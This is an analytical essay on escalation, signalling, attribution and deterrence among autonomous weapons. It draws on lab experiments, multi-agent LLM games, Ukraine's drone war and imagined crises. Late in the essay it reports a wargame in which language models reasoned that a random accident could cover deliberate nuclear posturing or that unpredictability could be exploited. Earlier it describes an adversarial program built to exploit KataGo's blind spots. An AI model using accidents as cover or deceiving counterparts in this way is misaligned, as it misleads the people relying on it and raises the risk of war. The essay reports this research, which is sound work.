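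Response ratios can also change with the level of force. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet, 2016), 16 pairs of strangers sat on either side of a curtain and took turns pressing on each other's finger through a robotic lever. The researchers told them to return exactly the force they had felt. People returned too much when the push was weak and too little when it was strong, so the exchanges settled at a low level instead of escalating. When other pairs sat face to face, 22 of the 30 people returned much less than they received, and the force quickly faded.

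Pressing fingers in a laboratory is very different from being shot at, but the result suggests designing software so that its response ratio falls well below one as fire gets heavier. Such software can limit an exchange that it would otherwise escalate.

Many military rules work the other way, allowing a stronger response to heavier fire. Suppose B's ratio is 0.8 for small attacks but rises to 1.0 when incoming fire passes ten units, because B's software then calls in nearby boats. The exchange dies out below ten units, but above ten it grows by 20 per cent a round and doubles in about four rounds. B's navy could stage a hundred small incidents, see every one end quietly, and still have a system that would escalate out of control after a single large volley.

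Learning makes the outcome harder to predict. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. A program learning alone this way is certain to find the best strategy if modest conditions are met. When several programs learn at once, each keeps changing the conditions the others are learning about, and they may cycle through strategies without settling. In some theoretical studies, behaviour became chaotic as the number of learners grew, meaning that a tiny difference at the start could lead to a completely different result. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

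### Two cyber defences that strike back

Velez-Green, writing in Defense One, gives the example of two cyber defences that keep counter-attacking each other, where ammunition is less of a limit. Country A's defences may have no record that A's own spies broke into country B's network first, so they treat B's counter-attack as unprovoked. The exchange can spread even if it crosses no preset limit, as attacks knock out some networks and others come online to retaliate in their place.

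If operators on both sides notice the escalation in time, they face what Velez-Green called a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever stops alone is exposed. The outlook is better in the response-ratio model. If B stops and A's software only reacts, the exchange ends after one more blow because A has nothing left to react to. Stopping first is dangerous only if A's software would keep attacking or people in A would exploit the lull.

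B's operator does not know whether A's software only reacts or will keep attacking even if B stops. Suppose B will suffer 10 units of damage if it carries on, whichever is true. If B stops, it will suffer 1 unit if A's software only reacts, and 30 if A's software keeps attacking. With these invented numbers, B should stop only if its operator is at least 69 per cent sure that A's software only reacts. Both operators may be running purely reactive systems and want to stop, yet each carries on because the other's rules are secret.

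An operator could pause its attacks for a few seconds and learn from how the rival responds. This would risk little if each attack did little damage. But a few seconds is a long time in an automated attack, and the operator would still have to work out whether the rival was continuing to attack or had stopped, with its last attacks still arriving.

### Testing against a stranger

Scharre wrote that to control an autonomous system effectively, operators must be able to predict how it will behave where they use it and correct it if it goes wrong. In a disputed strait, predicting how one boat will behave requires predicting how the rival's boats will behave too. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) concluded that events arising from two adversaries' systems "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen".

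A navy can't test its machines against a real opponent's in advance, but it can test them against guesses about the opponent's firing rules. If those rules had ten settings with five options each, there would be about 9.8 million possible combinations. A simulator running one encounter per second would take 113 days to try them all. Simulation can therefore expose many dangerous combinations before any boat goes to sea, but it can't show what would happen if the rival's rules included a setting that nobody had thought of.

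If an armed autonomous boat gets through 3,000 independent simulated encounters without wrongly opening fire, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. That confidence extends to real encounters only if they resemble the simulated ones.

In wartime, tests may not resemble the opposing machines for long. In April 2024 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for defence technology, asked developers for interceptor drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. Russia responded with much faster jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell. An interceptor that passed every test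 against the 2024 requirement could still have been too slow to catch the drones Russia was using two years later.

An opponent can also build a machine to exploit a particular weakness in another machine. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Although amateurs could beat their program, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It had learned to steer KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, a weakness that KataGo's many games against strong players had not revealed.

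Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo to practise against. A red team, a group that plays the enemy in a test, can likewise practise against its own navy's software and find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. But it has to guess at the enemy's software, and even if it fails to break a system, a cleverer opponent might succeed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers have to invent those adversaries.

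Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software will obey a stated rule whatever input it receives, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It could show that a boat's software will never return more than 0.8 units for each unit its sensors report, but not that the sensors are right or that the rival's ratio is below 1.25, as it would have to be for the exchange to die out.

A proof that the boat will fire no more than ten shots without a new order is more useful, because it does not depend on what the rival does. Verification is therefore best for checking limits on one's own side. Even then, it works much better on a short piece of code that controls the trigger than on a large neural network that identifies targets.

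Systems that keep learning cause a further problem. Operational testers try out a weapon under the conditions where troops will use it, and they normally approve a fixed version. A weapon that keeps learning during a patrol is no longer the version they approved.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Navy, turns concerns like these into a checklist of 565 questions in 13 categories. One category covers whether tests represent the expected environment as fully as practicable, and another covers whether a mission's length and area could invalidate commanders' earlier risk assessment. A learning weapon does badly on both, since a longer mission gives it more time to change.

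Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to limit how often the most important systems learn and how much they change each time. These limits would make testing more meaningful, but a navy at war would be reluctant to accept them if the enemy's weapons could still adapt without limits.

### Experiments with interacting AI agents

Researchers can't put two navies' secret software in the same simulator, but they can study how AI agents interact in games. Hammond and colleagues describe one such test, GovSim, in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 language models tested, the best prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. In games of this kind, when one agent starts taking more, others often respond by taking more too, which corresponds to a response ratio above one.

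How often agents cooperate can depend heavily on the model they are based on, so testing against one model may be poor preparation for facing another. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, successive generations of agents could inherit strategies that had worked for earlier ones. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those based on Google's Gemini were often below 60 per cent.

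*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a game that is closer to a military crisis. In each period, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. Letting the agents send each other messages cut this to 42.5 per cent. When the number of periods was fixed, every game ended in an attack. Game theory predicts this, because an agent that expects an attack in the last period has reason to attack in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

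Most of these wars began almost at once. Even in the version with a fixed end, peace lasted an average of only 1.7 periods. This looks more like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described than a gradual exchange of fire. Because the first attack ended the game, the experiment could not show whether the agents would have escalated or de-escalated afterwards.

These results apply only loosely to weapons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on unstable interactions has used small, abstract games. The agents did not have to manage limited ammunition or answer to senior officers. A patrol boat's firing rules may also be far simpler than a language model, and so easier to analyse if an investigator can see them. Language models are more likely to influence a war by advising commanders than by controlling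 weapons. Discussing that use, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody yet has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

Better models may not solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal, such as the two drivers, to become rarer as AI improves. But they warn that conflict between agents with different goals could get worse, because each agent would become better at pursuing its own side's interests.

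### Machine against machine in Ukraine

The air war over Ukraine has provided the most experience of machines fighting machines. Russia launched more than 41,500 Shahed-type attack drones in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 2,800 in the whole of 2023, according to Defence24. Ukraine sends up interceptor drones that cost an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 each.

People still make most of the important decisions. Varenikova reports in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* that SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in June 2026 that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted attacks on Shahed-type drones since November, out of thousands of interceptions in total. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described a more automated system that the army had tested in combat in the Kharkiv region. According to Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor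 interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*, an operator selects a Russian drone on a screen and orders the attack, and the interceptor then plots its own course and locks on to the target.

Faster targets strain this arrangement. Jet-powered drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). A third of these drones got past Ukraine's defences in October. A Ukrainian brigade says its ground robot shot one down on 23 November (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). The robot may not have been autonomous, since a person can aim and fire a gun that a robot carries.

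Harasym and colleagues describe no case in which the two sides' machines escalated each other's fire without human decisions, and the way these drones work makes one unlikely. A Shahed flies towards a target on the ground and usually does not shoot at the interceptor chasing it, so its response ratio is zero. The interceptor typically destroys itself in the attack and can't respond afterwards. People decide how many drones to launch the next night.

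The two sides react to each other over months, so engineers and generals have time to think between moves. Ukraine built interceptors, Russia built faster drones, and Ukraine set about building faster interceptors. By 3 November Ukrainian forces had shot down or disabled 56 of the 74 jet-powered drones that attacked in a single day, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones*. Russia claims that one of its new reconnaissance drones dodged 16 interceptors, although Defence24 suspects that the video of this combines clips of several drones, some of which may have been hit.

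The war in Ukraine is good evidence that opponents change their machines faster than a peacetime testing programme could follow, but it is a poor test of whether those machines would escalate by reacting to each other. Russia and Ukraine are already at war and want to do each other as much damage as they can, so if automated fire did grow beyond what commanders intended, it would be hard to distinguish from the fire they had ordered. Such escalation would be easier to recognise between two countries at peace whose machines could return each other's fire.

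## Signals, misread intent and unclear authorship

If machines from two countries at peace exchange fire, each government will want to know whether the other meant it. Asking is not enough, because a government planning an attack has as much reason to deny it as an innocent one. Theories of signalling address how rivals can show their intentions when both have a motive to lie.

### Costly moves and visible restraint

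A signal is easier to believe if a government that was bluffing would hesitate to send it. In a 1997 article, the American political scientist James Fearon distinguished two types of such signals. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would humiliate it at home if it backed down.

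Schelling added that a threat must come with an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Restraint can provide that assurance if the other side notices. A crew that fires across another ship's bow shows that it could have hit the ship and chose not to.

Rivals also respect unwritten limits, such as a river that neither army crosses. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military publication, draws on the strategist Richard Smoke, who defined escalation as crossing such a limit. By that definition, a small act can be a serious escalation, while even a large act may not be one if it stays within those limits.

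A pause in attacks can invite a reply, though the other side may not give one. In May 1965 the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for about five days and tried to pass a note to the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow. The embassy returned the note, and the bombing resumed.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, studied why such messages go wrong in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe, and tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. They may mistake one officer's blunder for policy, and could easily do the same with a software fault.

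### What a machine changes

When an uncrewed boat does something threatening, somebody may have ordered it, a general rule may have permitted it, or the boat may have malfunctioned. All three can look the same on a radar screen. The captain of a crewed ship who steers at a destroyer is visibly risking the lives aboard, which is some evidence of his orders. An uncrewed boat on the same course doesn't show that anyone has accepted a risk, or even knows there is one.

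Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagined an American fighter flying over the South China Sea with four autonomous escorts. When a Chinese drone comes too close, an escort rams it to protect the pilot. Someone had approved the rule that allowed the collision but no one ordered it, so neither "accident" nor "attack" describes it well. Leys expected such patrols to make crises more likely but less dangerous, because governments would send machines where they would not send pilots, and the loss of a machine would cause less anger.

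The machine may also misread signals sent to it. A sailor can recognise a shot across the bow as a warning, but software that counts incoming rounds may treat it as an attack that missed, and fire back. A boat that stops firing for 20 seconds to reload looks the same as one whose owner is offering a truce. On land, Leys noted, a weapon would have to distinguish an enemy soldier from one trying to surrender, which is harder than telling a tank from a minivan.

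Programmers can write rules for the more obvious signals, such as holding fire when a ship launches a certain flare. But an enemy who learned the rule could launch the flare and then attack. A navy that wants rivals to recognise its restraint therefore has to give away some of its tactics. To limit the risk, it could publish only a few rules, such as how close its boats will come to a foreign ship.

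A machine that can interpret a signal still has to receive it. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China agree to a ceasefire after two weeks of fighting, but American autonomous submersibles are out of contact and one sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they can't call off the remaining submersibles, and China ends the talks. The Americans wanted the ceasefire but could not give the assurance that Schelling thought a bargain needs.

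### A boat on a collision course

Suppose the radar on an autonomous patrol boat fails, so its software doesn't detect a rival's warship lying across its route. The boat heads for the ship at 40 knots. The warship's captain notices the boat eight kilometres away and wants to stop it before it comes within one kilometre, which leaves about five minutes and 40 seconds. The captain can't assume the boat is harmless, because in October 2000 two suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 American sailors aboard the destroyer USS Cole.

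The captain could explain the approach in at least five ways:

- Attack: somebody has ordered the boat to ram the ship or explode beside it.
- Harassment: somebody has ordered a close pass to frighten the crew.
- A standing rule: the software approaches any foreign warship to identify it.
- A fault: the boat doesn't know the ship is there.
- Interference: a third party has taken control of the boat or is feeding it false data.

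Several checks could help to separate these explanations. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Check | What it could reveal | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Look for other boats moving in or targeting radars switching on | A planned attack would probably involve more than one boat | 1 minute |
| Radio a warning and fire flares | A turn away suggests that the boat or its operator understood, but silence means little with nobody aboard | 1 minute |
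| Move out of the boat's path | A boat that follows is tracking the ship, while one that keeps straight on probably isn't | 2 minutes |
| Have headquarters call the boat's owner | The owner may admit a fault or try to stop the boat | 15 minutes or more |
| Recover the boat and examine its software | Investigators may find the order, rule, fault or intruder responsible | Weeks or months |

The captain has time for the first three checks even if the crew does them one after another. Moving aside is the most useful, though it can give much stronger evidence against an attack than for one. Suppose the captain initially sees a 10 per cent chance of an attack, and expects an attacking boat to follow the ship 95 per cent of the time and any other boat 20 per cent of the time. If the boat keeps straight on, the chance of an attack drops below 1 per cent. If it follows, the chance rises only to about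 35 per cent, because the boat may instead be harassing the ship or obeying a rule to identify it.

None of the quick checks can reliably distinguish an order from a standing rule, or a fault from a hack. But the captain doesn't need to know who is responsible to defend the ship. If the boat is still approaching when it is one kilometre away, the crew can destroy it, and the government can take days to work out why it came. Destroying the boat becomes much more dangerous if the rules of engagement also require the ship to attack the boat's companions or the station controlling them. Those attacks would punish the owner before anyone knew whether the owner had done anything.

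Destroying the boat may also destroy the best evidence. In the scenario with the submersibles, the war began when an American drone attacked a Chinese air-defence system and both were lost along with their logs. Leys mentions a proposal by the Defense Science Board for a "black box" that records why a weapon acted as it did. A recorder that floated free or transmitted its data ashore would be more likely to survive. The country that owned it would still have to persuade a suspicious rival that the data were genuine, and might have to reveal how its weapons choose targets.

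### "The machine did it"

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. India waited two days before blaming a technical malfunction. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. In August India dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure, so the malfunction explanation had been at best incomplete.

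The excuse worked partly because the launch made no sense as an attack. A single missile without a warhead crossed the border, killed nobody and gained India nothing. A rival would have less reason to believe that a malfunction was to blame if a missile sank its best ship on the eve of a battle.

A government that calls an attack an accident can make the excuse more credible by accepting a loss. It could withdraw every boat of the same type from service, compensate the victims or let foreign inspectors examine the wreck. Withdrawing the boats is the most convincing step in a crisis, because a government planning further attacks would need some of them.

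A government could also falsely blame a malfunction to cover for testing a rival's defences. Repeated claims of malfunction should make the rival suspicious. If a fleet has one dangerous malfunction a year on average, and its malfunctions are independent, the chance of three or more in a given month is about 1 in 11,000. But one bad update to software that the boats share could cause three genuine accidents in a week, and the owner would look guilty even though it was telling the truth.

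A government that wants to back down can use a rival's claim that a weapon malfunctioned, even if it doubts the claim. Leys imagined a Russian air-defence battery shooting down a Turkish military jet with politicians aboard. Russia blames the targeting software, and Turkey asks its NATO allies for military action. The United States can't check Russia's story, but it can cite the possible malfunction as a reason for inspections and talks instead of air strikes. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys wrote. He also recognised that leaders might blame the weapon's owner anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

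Experimental evidence suggests that blaming the machine may not be a persuasive excuse. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) presented American national security experts with crisis scenarios in two survey experiments. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when an accident that killed American troops involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. Leys cites a separate study in which autonomy did not reduce the responsibility that people assigned to civilian and military leaders when things went wrong. These were judgements about hypothetical events, and the experts were considering the deaths of soldiers rather than the loss of a boat. The results are still evidence against the hope that people will forgive a machine's mistake more readily than a person's.

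But disbelief doesn't always lead to escalation. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America, as The Forge recounts. Yet Iran was exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, and about two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution.

AI systems that advise leaders might treat an accident as an opportunity. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The simulation randomly replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one and told only that model. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. In one, Anthropic's Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned that it could exploit a reputation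 for being unpredictable.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objected that the accidents in the study could only escalate a crisis. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, an accident made it one to three steps more severe 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Two of the study's three all-out nuclear wars resulted from this rule, and the game ended before the side responsible could explain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model may exploit an accident than that accidents between AI-advised governments would lead to war.

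### When a third party starts the fight

During the Cold War, some strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Nobody ever started one, and many specialists thought the idea unworkable.

James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argued in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two states, was becoming more plausible. A terrorist group that wanted a nuclear disaster might find it easier to deceive two nuclear powers than to build a bomb. Johnson described three fictional versions in Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic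 nuclear war*. In one, a group carries out cyberattacks on two states and makes each believe the other is responsible. In another, it floods social media with false evidence that one state is moving its mobile nuclear launchers. In the third, hackers plant a fake video in one state's intelligence system that shows the other state's generals plotting a first strike.

His real example is milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry had plenty of time to respond that the report was false, and the exchange did not escalate.

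Autonomous patrols could make it easier for a third party to start a conflict between two countries, because it would not need to convince any officials. A group that captured one country's armed boat, or broke into its software, could use it to shoot at a rival's. The rival's boats might return fire at every similar boat nearby, which would look like an unprovoked attack to the first country. The machines would respond before people had asked who was behind the first shot.

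Getting from there to war would be much harder. The attacker would have to strike during a crisis, when leaders already expected the worst, and do enough damage to make them want revenge. The victim would have to retaliate before the accused government could prove its innocence or at least raise doubts. The attacker would also have to hide its role and keep false evidence consistent across sensors it might not know about. In June 2021, ship-tracking data falsely showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Johnson accepts that software might expose a deception in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through private channels.

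Governments that know how easily someone could fake an attack may also become harder to fool. Horowitz raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about how they use it in early warning and strikes. But the same caution could help a real attacker, who could blame hackers to gain time while the victim investigated.

A government has a practical reason to settle attribution first, since it can't retaliate without deciding whom to hit. But politicians may disagree about who was responsible, as Kreps notes in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*. After the Russian hacking of 2016, Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham called for aggressive measures, while Donald Trump, then president-elect, said Russia's role was unclear.

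In March 2010, an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, killing 46 sailors. South Korea waited almost eight weeks for an international team to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. North Korea denied it. South Korea then cut off most trade with the North but did not attack it. It could wait because the attack was over and its other forces were not in immediate danger.

In August 1964, two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a night attack by North Vietnamese boats. A real attack two days earlier had made the report easy to believe. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and recommended a full evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that same day without waiting for that evaluation. Historians now generally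 agree that the second attack never happened.

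## Deterring machines and using machines to make threats credible

To deter someone is to threaten them with consequences so that they choose not to act. RAND researchers noted in 2020 that this had until then meant people dissuading other people. An autonomous weapon is a poor target for a threat because it feels no fear and, as Sauer points out, has no instinct for self-preservation. A designer can program a boat to withdraw from a larger force, and a rival who knows this can drive the boat away. But the boat is then following a rule its designer chose earlier, and a threat can change that rule only if it reaches the people who set it while they can still alter it.

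### Before and after the launch

Governments should find it easiest to deter a rival from deploying machines at all, because officials can take weeks over that decision. In Leys's South China Sea scenario, China declares an air defence zone over disputed islands and an American patrol defies it. The patrol's escort rams a Chinese drone, and both governments then send more uncrewed patrols. Washington had plenty of time to consider China's warning, but defying it mostly put hardware at risk. To stop the patrols, China would have to threaten something Americans value more than drones, and a threat that large might be hard to believe.

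A country can deter an enemy from launching an autonomous weapon much as it deters the use of other weapons, as long as a person makes the decision to launch. South Korea bought 100 of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drones in 1997, according to Korea Peace Now (2020), a campaign group. North Korea could try to deter a South Korean commander from launching them by threatening to shell Seoul. Once a Harpy is in the air, the threat has no effect on it, though North Korean crews can still defend themselves by switching off their radars or trying to shoot it down. If a sensor triggers the launch, the last person a threat can influence is whoever switches the system on.

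A system that is already attacking is the hardest to coerce. In Leys's scenario of a ceasefire between the United States and China, American officials want to stop their submersibles but can't reach them, because earlier in the war China had destroyed much of the satellite network that would have carried the order.

Trying to influence the machines directly could make matters worse. In his RAND essay, Laird warned that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull as a chance to attack. They might also treat a show of resolve, meant to discourage an attack, as preparation for one.

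### Giving up the choice

A weapon that can't be deterred by threats can also be useful to its owner. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling applied the idea to nuclear crises. A threat is more credible if carrying it out no longer depends on a later choice.

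Suppose a government would lose 20 by letting a rival seize an island and 100 by fighting a war over it. Once the rival has landed, the government does better to give in, so its threat to fight is hard to believe. If the rival gains 20 from an unopposed landing and loses 100 in a war, landing is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of war is below one in six. A system that responded automatically would bring war whatever the government then preferred, so even a 20 per cent chance that one exists should be enough to deter the rival.

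However, the system would also respond to a false alarm. Suppose the rival would land in 10 per cent of years without the system and in 1 per cent with it. Without the system, the government loses an average of 2 a year. With it, the government loses an average of 1 a year from real landings, plus another 1 for each percentage point of annual risk that a false alarm starts a war. The system is therefore worth having only if that risk is below 1 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the chance of at least one accidental war in thirty years is about one in four.

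The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is an extreme example of this logic. It will automatically destroy life on earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. But it fails to deter a rogue American general from sending his bombers, because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

The closest real system was the Soviet Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. In the usual account, once officers had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

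Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it was of little use as a threat. Some people who worked on it later said it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if retaliation did not depend on their survival.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the United States needed its own dead hand. Their proposal went further than most accounts of Perimeter, since *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes them as saying that "the system itself would determine the response" from its assessment of the incoming attack. A later article in War on the Rocks described a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of an accidental launch outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation, though Russia has made no public pledge on this.

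Hammond and colleagues warn that inflexible commitments like Perimeter need fail-safes and oversight. The advice is sensible, but following it weakens the threat, because a rival who knows about a fail-safe has reason to expect the owner to use it.

### A sentry on the Korean border

A zone defended by weapons that fire on their own is a much more modest commitment. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1, a fixed robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It can spot a person two miles away by day, call out a warning and recognise raised hands as surrender. Its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Because civilians don't enter the zone, its engineers programmed it to treat anyone there as an enemy.

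Velez-Green argued that such a robot would make war less likely if it could fire without waiting for approval. It would not get tired or frightened, and it could respond to attacks in several places at once, so a North Korean invasion would be more likely to fail.

This is a good argument for a strong defence, but it has little to do with commitment. South Korean soldiers would shoot at an invading army anyway, and North Korea knows it. Automation makes the threat more credible only when a soldier might hesitate, such as when a lone figure could be a defector, and in those cases South Korea would often want the soldier to hesitate.

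### What the rival has to believe

Automation works as a commitment only if the rival knows about the delegation, believes that the owner can't reverse it, and understands what triggers the response. Software makes all three conditions difficult to meet.

Nobody outside South Korea can be sure whether the SGR-A1 has an automatic mode. The leader of its development team said in 2007 that a human should make the ultimate decision to shoot, which Velez-Green took to imply that the robot could make it. The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, insisted that a person had to authorise each shot. Velez-Green concluded that neither the company nor the government could admit to an automatic mode even if one existed, partly because of the bad publicity about killer robots. Governments may therefore falsely deny, or falsely claim, that they have delegated the decision to shoot to a machine.

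Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could support its claim with a demonstration, a public announcement or private messages. A demonstration would prove that the system can fire by itself, but not that the owner has left it in that mode.

Reversal is even harder to rule out. A rival can see a steering wheel lying on the road, but a navy that deletes its software's override could keep a copy. The rival would need proof that no engineer could restore the override. Owners also have good reasons to keep an off switch. Velez-Green wanted operators of sentries to have both a remote command and a manual switch, so they could stop a robot that had begun shooting the wrong people.

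The sentry does best on the third condition, since anyone can understand a rule against entering the zone. A rule about an "imminent attack" is much less clear, and if a neural network judges what counts as one, even the weapon's owner may be unable to say exactly what will trigger it. But a precise rule also shows a rival what it can do without triggering a response. If a government announces that its weapons will respond when 1,000 soldiers cross the border, its rival learns that it can send 900.

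### Five imagined crises

Leys used five scenarios to explore how autonomous weapons could affect threats and promises in a crisis.

| Crisis | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A Russian battery shoots down a Turkish jet | A possible malfunction gives governments a reason not to retaliate |
| American and Chinese patrols collide | Crises become more likely but less dangerous |
| Robots replace American soldiers in Korea | South Korea has less reason to trust America's promise to defend it |
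| A president threatens to bomb a regime if it attacks refugees | The threat becomes cheaper to carry out |
| American submersibles miss a ceasefire | The United States cannot promise to stop fighting |

The Korean scenario comes closest to a doomsday machine. American soldiers in South Korea could not stop a mass invasion, but, as Schelling wrote, "bluntly, they can die". Their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war, which is why strategists call them a tripwire. In the scenario, a report to Congress recommends replacing them with robotic sentries. South Korea welcomes the robots but wants the soldiers to stay. If the soldiers left, it might expand its own forces or even build nuclear weapons.

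Leys saw two ways to restore South Korea's confidence. The United States could keep soldiers alongside the robots, or it could program the robots to strike North Korea automatically once enough of its troops crossed the border. The robots would cut off contact with American commanders at that moment so that Washington couldn't call them off. He warned that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war. The commitment would also be incomplete, because Washington could reprogram the robots at any time before the invasion.

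In the refugee scenario, the president remains free to back down but has less reason to, because stealthy autonomous aircraft can get past the regime's air defences without risking pilots. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, a theoretical article on crisis diplomacy, predicts this advantage mainly when a strong state confronts a weak one. It predicts little effect between states that can badly hurt each other, because credible signals would still have to put people at risk. On that view, autonomous patrol boats would do little to make American threats to China, or Chinese threats to the United States, more believable.

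### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated nuclear threats in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version people kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should join the attack.

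| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

The second experiment dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Because the parliamentary sample was small, each member read both versions in random order. This gives more precise results but makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are looking for.

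The theory predicts that people will find an automated threat more believable and therefore be more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The members of parliament were more willing to back down from an automated threat but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that an automated system would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. Even in the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported attacking, depending on the version.

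In that experiment, automation also raised the expected chance of a mistaken Russian launch by 13 points, even if NATO held back. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could encourage a target to give in, but giving in makes sense only if it is safer than resisting. Automation raised the perceived danger of attacking by a similar 12 points, so on these figures holding back avoided no more risk than before. Participants may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in.

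In every experiment, participants in the automated version read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a government could persuade a rival of this in a real crisis. They also concern nuclear weapons, and the researchers leave it to others to study whether automation makes conventional threats more believable.

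### Reluctant leaders and rival commitments

A leader who automates a response gives up control over what could be the most important decision of their career. Schwartz and Horowitz expect many leaders to resist this. Rivals know that leaders are reluctant, so a claim to have automated the response can look like a bluff, especially if the dispute is minor.

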